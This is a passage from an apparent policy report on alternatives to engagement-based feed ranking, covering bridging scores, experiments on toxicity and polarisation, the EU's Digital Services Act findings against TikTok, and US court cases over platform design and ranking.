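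| Post | Approval among Democrats | Approval among Republicans | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Republican senator | 80% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| Explanation of a new housing law | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The attack ranks first by average approval but well behind under bridging. X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, applies a similar principle to the notes. In 2022 Twitter's researchers found that notes with diverse support scored better for helpfulness and for correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 likewise found that comments with politically mixed engagement tended to be of much higher quality.

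To game this score, someone has to fake approval from the side that dislikes the post. Suppose 100 Republicans see the attack and 10 approve. If 50 fake accounts pass as Republicans and approve too, the rate rises to 60 out of 150, or 40%, and the attack draws level. A platform can make this harder by judging an account's side from a long history of behaviour, but a patient group could build such a history. Creators can also score well honestly by avoiding politics and posting things almost everyone likes, such as puppies.

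Stray and colleagues tested several related ideas in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose combined results are given earlier in this report. Two of the five alternatives individually produced statistically significant reductions in affective polarisation. One promoted compassion and demoted insults, and lowered the polarisation index by 0.042 standard deviations. The other added credible news, up to 15% of the feed, and lowered the index by 0.044.

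The version closest to the table replaced political posts with other political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. It had no significant effect on polarisation and was the only one of the five versions that reduced time on X. These results are discouraging for bridging in the strict sense but not decisive, because each version had only about 1,400 participants and the language model predicted approval instead of counting it.

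Promoting kind language without demoting insults had no significant effect either. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance, so it is too early to conclude that demoting insults is responsible for any effect.

### The price of hiding insults

A feed that holds people for less time usually loses advertising revenue immediately. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured this loss for one change. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them. It hid any post or comment that a classifier estimated more than 30% of people would call toxic, which was 7% of what people would otherwise have seen.

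Those people spent 1.3 minutes (9%) less a day on Facebook. They saw 2.3 (27%) fewer advertisements a day there and 0.5 (6%) fewer on Twitter. At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand views, 2.3 advertisements are worth about 1.5 cents. If 100 million people reacted the same way, Facebook would lose roughly $560 million a year. The participants were heavy users of desktop computers, so this estimate shows only the order of magnitude.

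The same people spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other websites, such as Reddit. A company that reduces toxic material alone therefore loses some of its users' time to competitors. It also misses some of the benefit, because people who saw less toxic material wrote less of it. The average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Both findings support a rule that binds every platform at once.

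People who used the feed less weren't necessarily worse off. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. But there were signs that people wanted more money to read similar hateful posts again. Posts that were merely profane had no such effect, and people found them more entertaining than the clean versions.

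The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's combined changes reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's current ranking isn't always the best one even for its own business. X, for example, may have been earning less than it could. How a better feed affects time spent seems to depend on the platform and on whether the change removes posts or replaces them with something people want.

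### Who decides what is good?

Every alternative to engagement ranking depends on somebody's judgement. Companies write the guidelines that raters follow and choose the survey questions, and a language model applies its own standard for what counts as caring. Hendrix suggested to Stray and Iyer that platforms are making "social engineering decisions". Iyer replied that not choosing is still a choice, and that there is nothing natural about ranking politics and health by engagement. Publishers had told Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of.

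Iyer is right, but a company's idea of quality wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. Asking users doesn't fully solve this, because a company can try different questions until one gives the result it wants. Cunningham and colleagues report that former Facebook employees have claimed the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. The researchers say a company can in this way use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention.

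Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* notes that platforms have treated posts as hate speech when members of minority groups were quoting abuse they had received. It also acknowledges that a company or government could use the paper's method to impose values on a population.

Bridging doesn't require a central authority to judge each post, but someone has to choose which divide to bridge. If posts are ranked by whether they please both Democrats and Republicans, a joke about a small religious group might rank above an accurate report that is unwelcome to both parties.

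It is probably best to rank feeds for narrow targets. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it very hard to improve general wellbeing. A penalty for headlines that readers themselves call misleading is also fairly easy to defend, unlike a score for the quality of political opinions, where the people who lose reach will reasonably want to know who set the score.

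Giving users the choice still leaves much of the decision to whoever sets the default, because many people don't change their settings. When Meta let people opt in to hiding the number of likes, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden.

Outsiders can also offer alternatives. Bluesky, a rival to X, lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have designed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) presents its browser extension as a way around the platforms' "sole power" to study feed ranking. But people mostly use social media on phones, where Stray and colleagues couldn't change the feeds.

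If better ranking costs money and few users will switch, companies may need outside pressure to adopt it. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment with American liberals and conservatives, which found that simple changes to how an algorithm selects posts can affect the beliefs people form. Jason Burton and his colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary, because platforms may hesitate to adopt a method that threatens their business.

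### What European law asks of a ranking

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, doesn't specify what companies must rank for. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess carefully the risks their services create or worsen, including through the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains how the European Commission, which enforces the law, has applied both articles to TikTok.

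In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised feed, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". Further findings on the protection of minors followed in July. The third announcement, on November 6, dealt most directly with ranking. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

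The Commission objects to the feed's indifference, since the same mechanism gives a guitarist more guitar lessons and a lonely teenager more videos about loneliness. It thinks TikTok should have recognised where this goes wrong and done more about it, but it isn't asking the company to stop learning from users' behaviour.

A company can respond to preliminary findings before any final decision. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

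Other critics think the law is moving too slowly. The German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), counts five preliminary findings against TikTok but no far-reaching consequences so far, and argues that the European Commission could already step in. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, cites Amnesty International's research on children whose feeds filled with depressive and suicidal videos, and calls for clear, binding rules instead of quick fixes.

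Binding rules are also hard to word. A duty to take "reasonable" measures lets TikTok decide what is enough, at least until the Commission disagrees. A precise rule, such as a limit of three sad videos in a row, would be easy to check, but TikTok could comply and still show mostly sad videos by inserting a different kind after every third one.

The Act also lets users avoid personalised ranking. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. A version without profiling can still be ranked for engagement. For example, a platform could comply by showing everyone the most-liked videos in the country. Platforms also only have to offer this version as an option, and research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of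 users had opted out of its ranked feed.

### Design, content and free speech in American courts

In the United States, Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects platforms from legal responsibility for what their users post. To get around it, lawyers for people who say social media harmed them have challenged features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

The approach worked in the first trial, in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had set a penalty of $375 million against Meta for harming children's mental health and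 safety. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". It appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July, and YouTube did the same, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

A larger case ended without a verdict. In August, Ruwitch (2026) reported in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* that four states had begun arguing in a federal court in Oakland that Meta knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger. Just over a week later, Meta agreed to pay $16.68 billion (Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*) and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A settlement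 sets no precedent, so other courts still have to decide how far a platform is liable for its design.

Ranking is the hardest feature to fit into these cases. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain, but ranking works only by choosing among them. In Los Angeles the companies repeatedly objected that the questions were straying into content. Techdirt has long criticised Meta, but its *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warns supporters of the verdicts to think about what they are cheering for. One reason for caution is that an endless feed of dull videos would addict nobody. If a feature is harmful only because of the posts it delivers, a lawsuit about design may in practice punish a platform for carrying speech.

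Some states have regulated ranking directly. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that limit the use of information about minors to select posts for their feeds, unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, argued that California's law violates the First Amendment right to free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the law. The states argue that parents should decide whether a company may use a child's behaviour to hold the child's attention. The industry replies that choosing what to show is an editorial act, like laying out a newspaper, and that checking ages burdens adults too.

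Whether ranking is speech may depend on whether the platform is indifferent to how posts win attention. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they apply their own standards to decide what a feed contains. It did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online". A platform that penalises false or cruel posts therefore has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than one that only predicts clicks.

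Indifference has also helped platforms in court. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by recommending its posts. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because the algorithms appeared "agnostic" about content and matched any post with any user likely to look at it.

A company that calls its ranking speech to resist state regulation may also weaken its defence against private lawsuits, because Section 230 covers only other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after trying a choking "challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. A federal appeals court drew on *Moody* to hold that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect the company from claims about them. Other courts have treated recommendations as part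 of publishing what users post, which Section 230 does protect.
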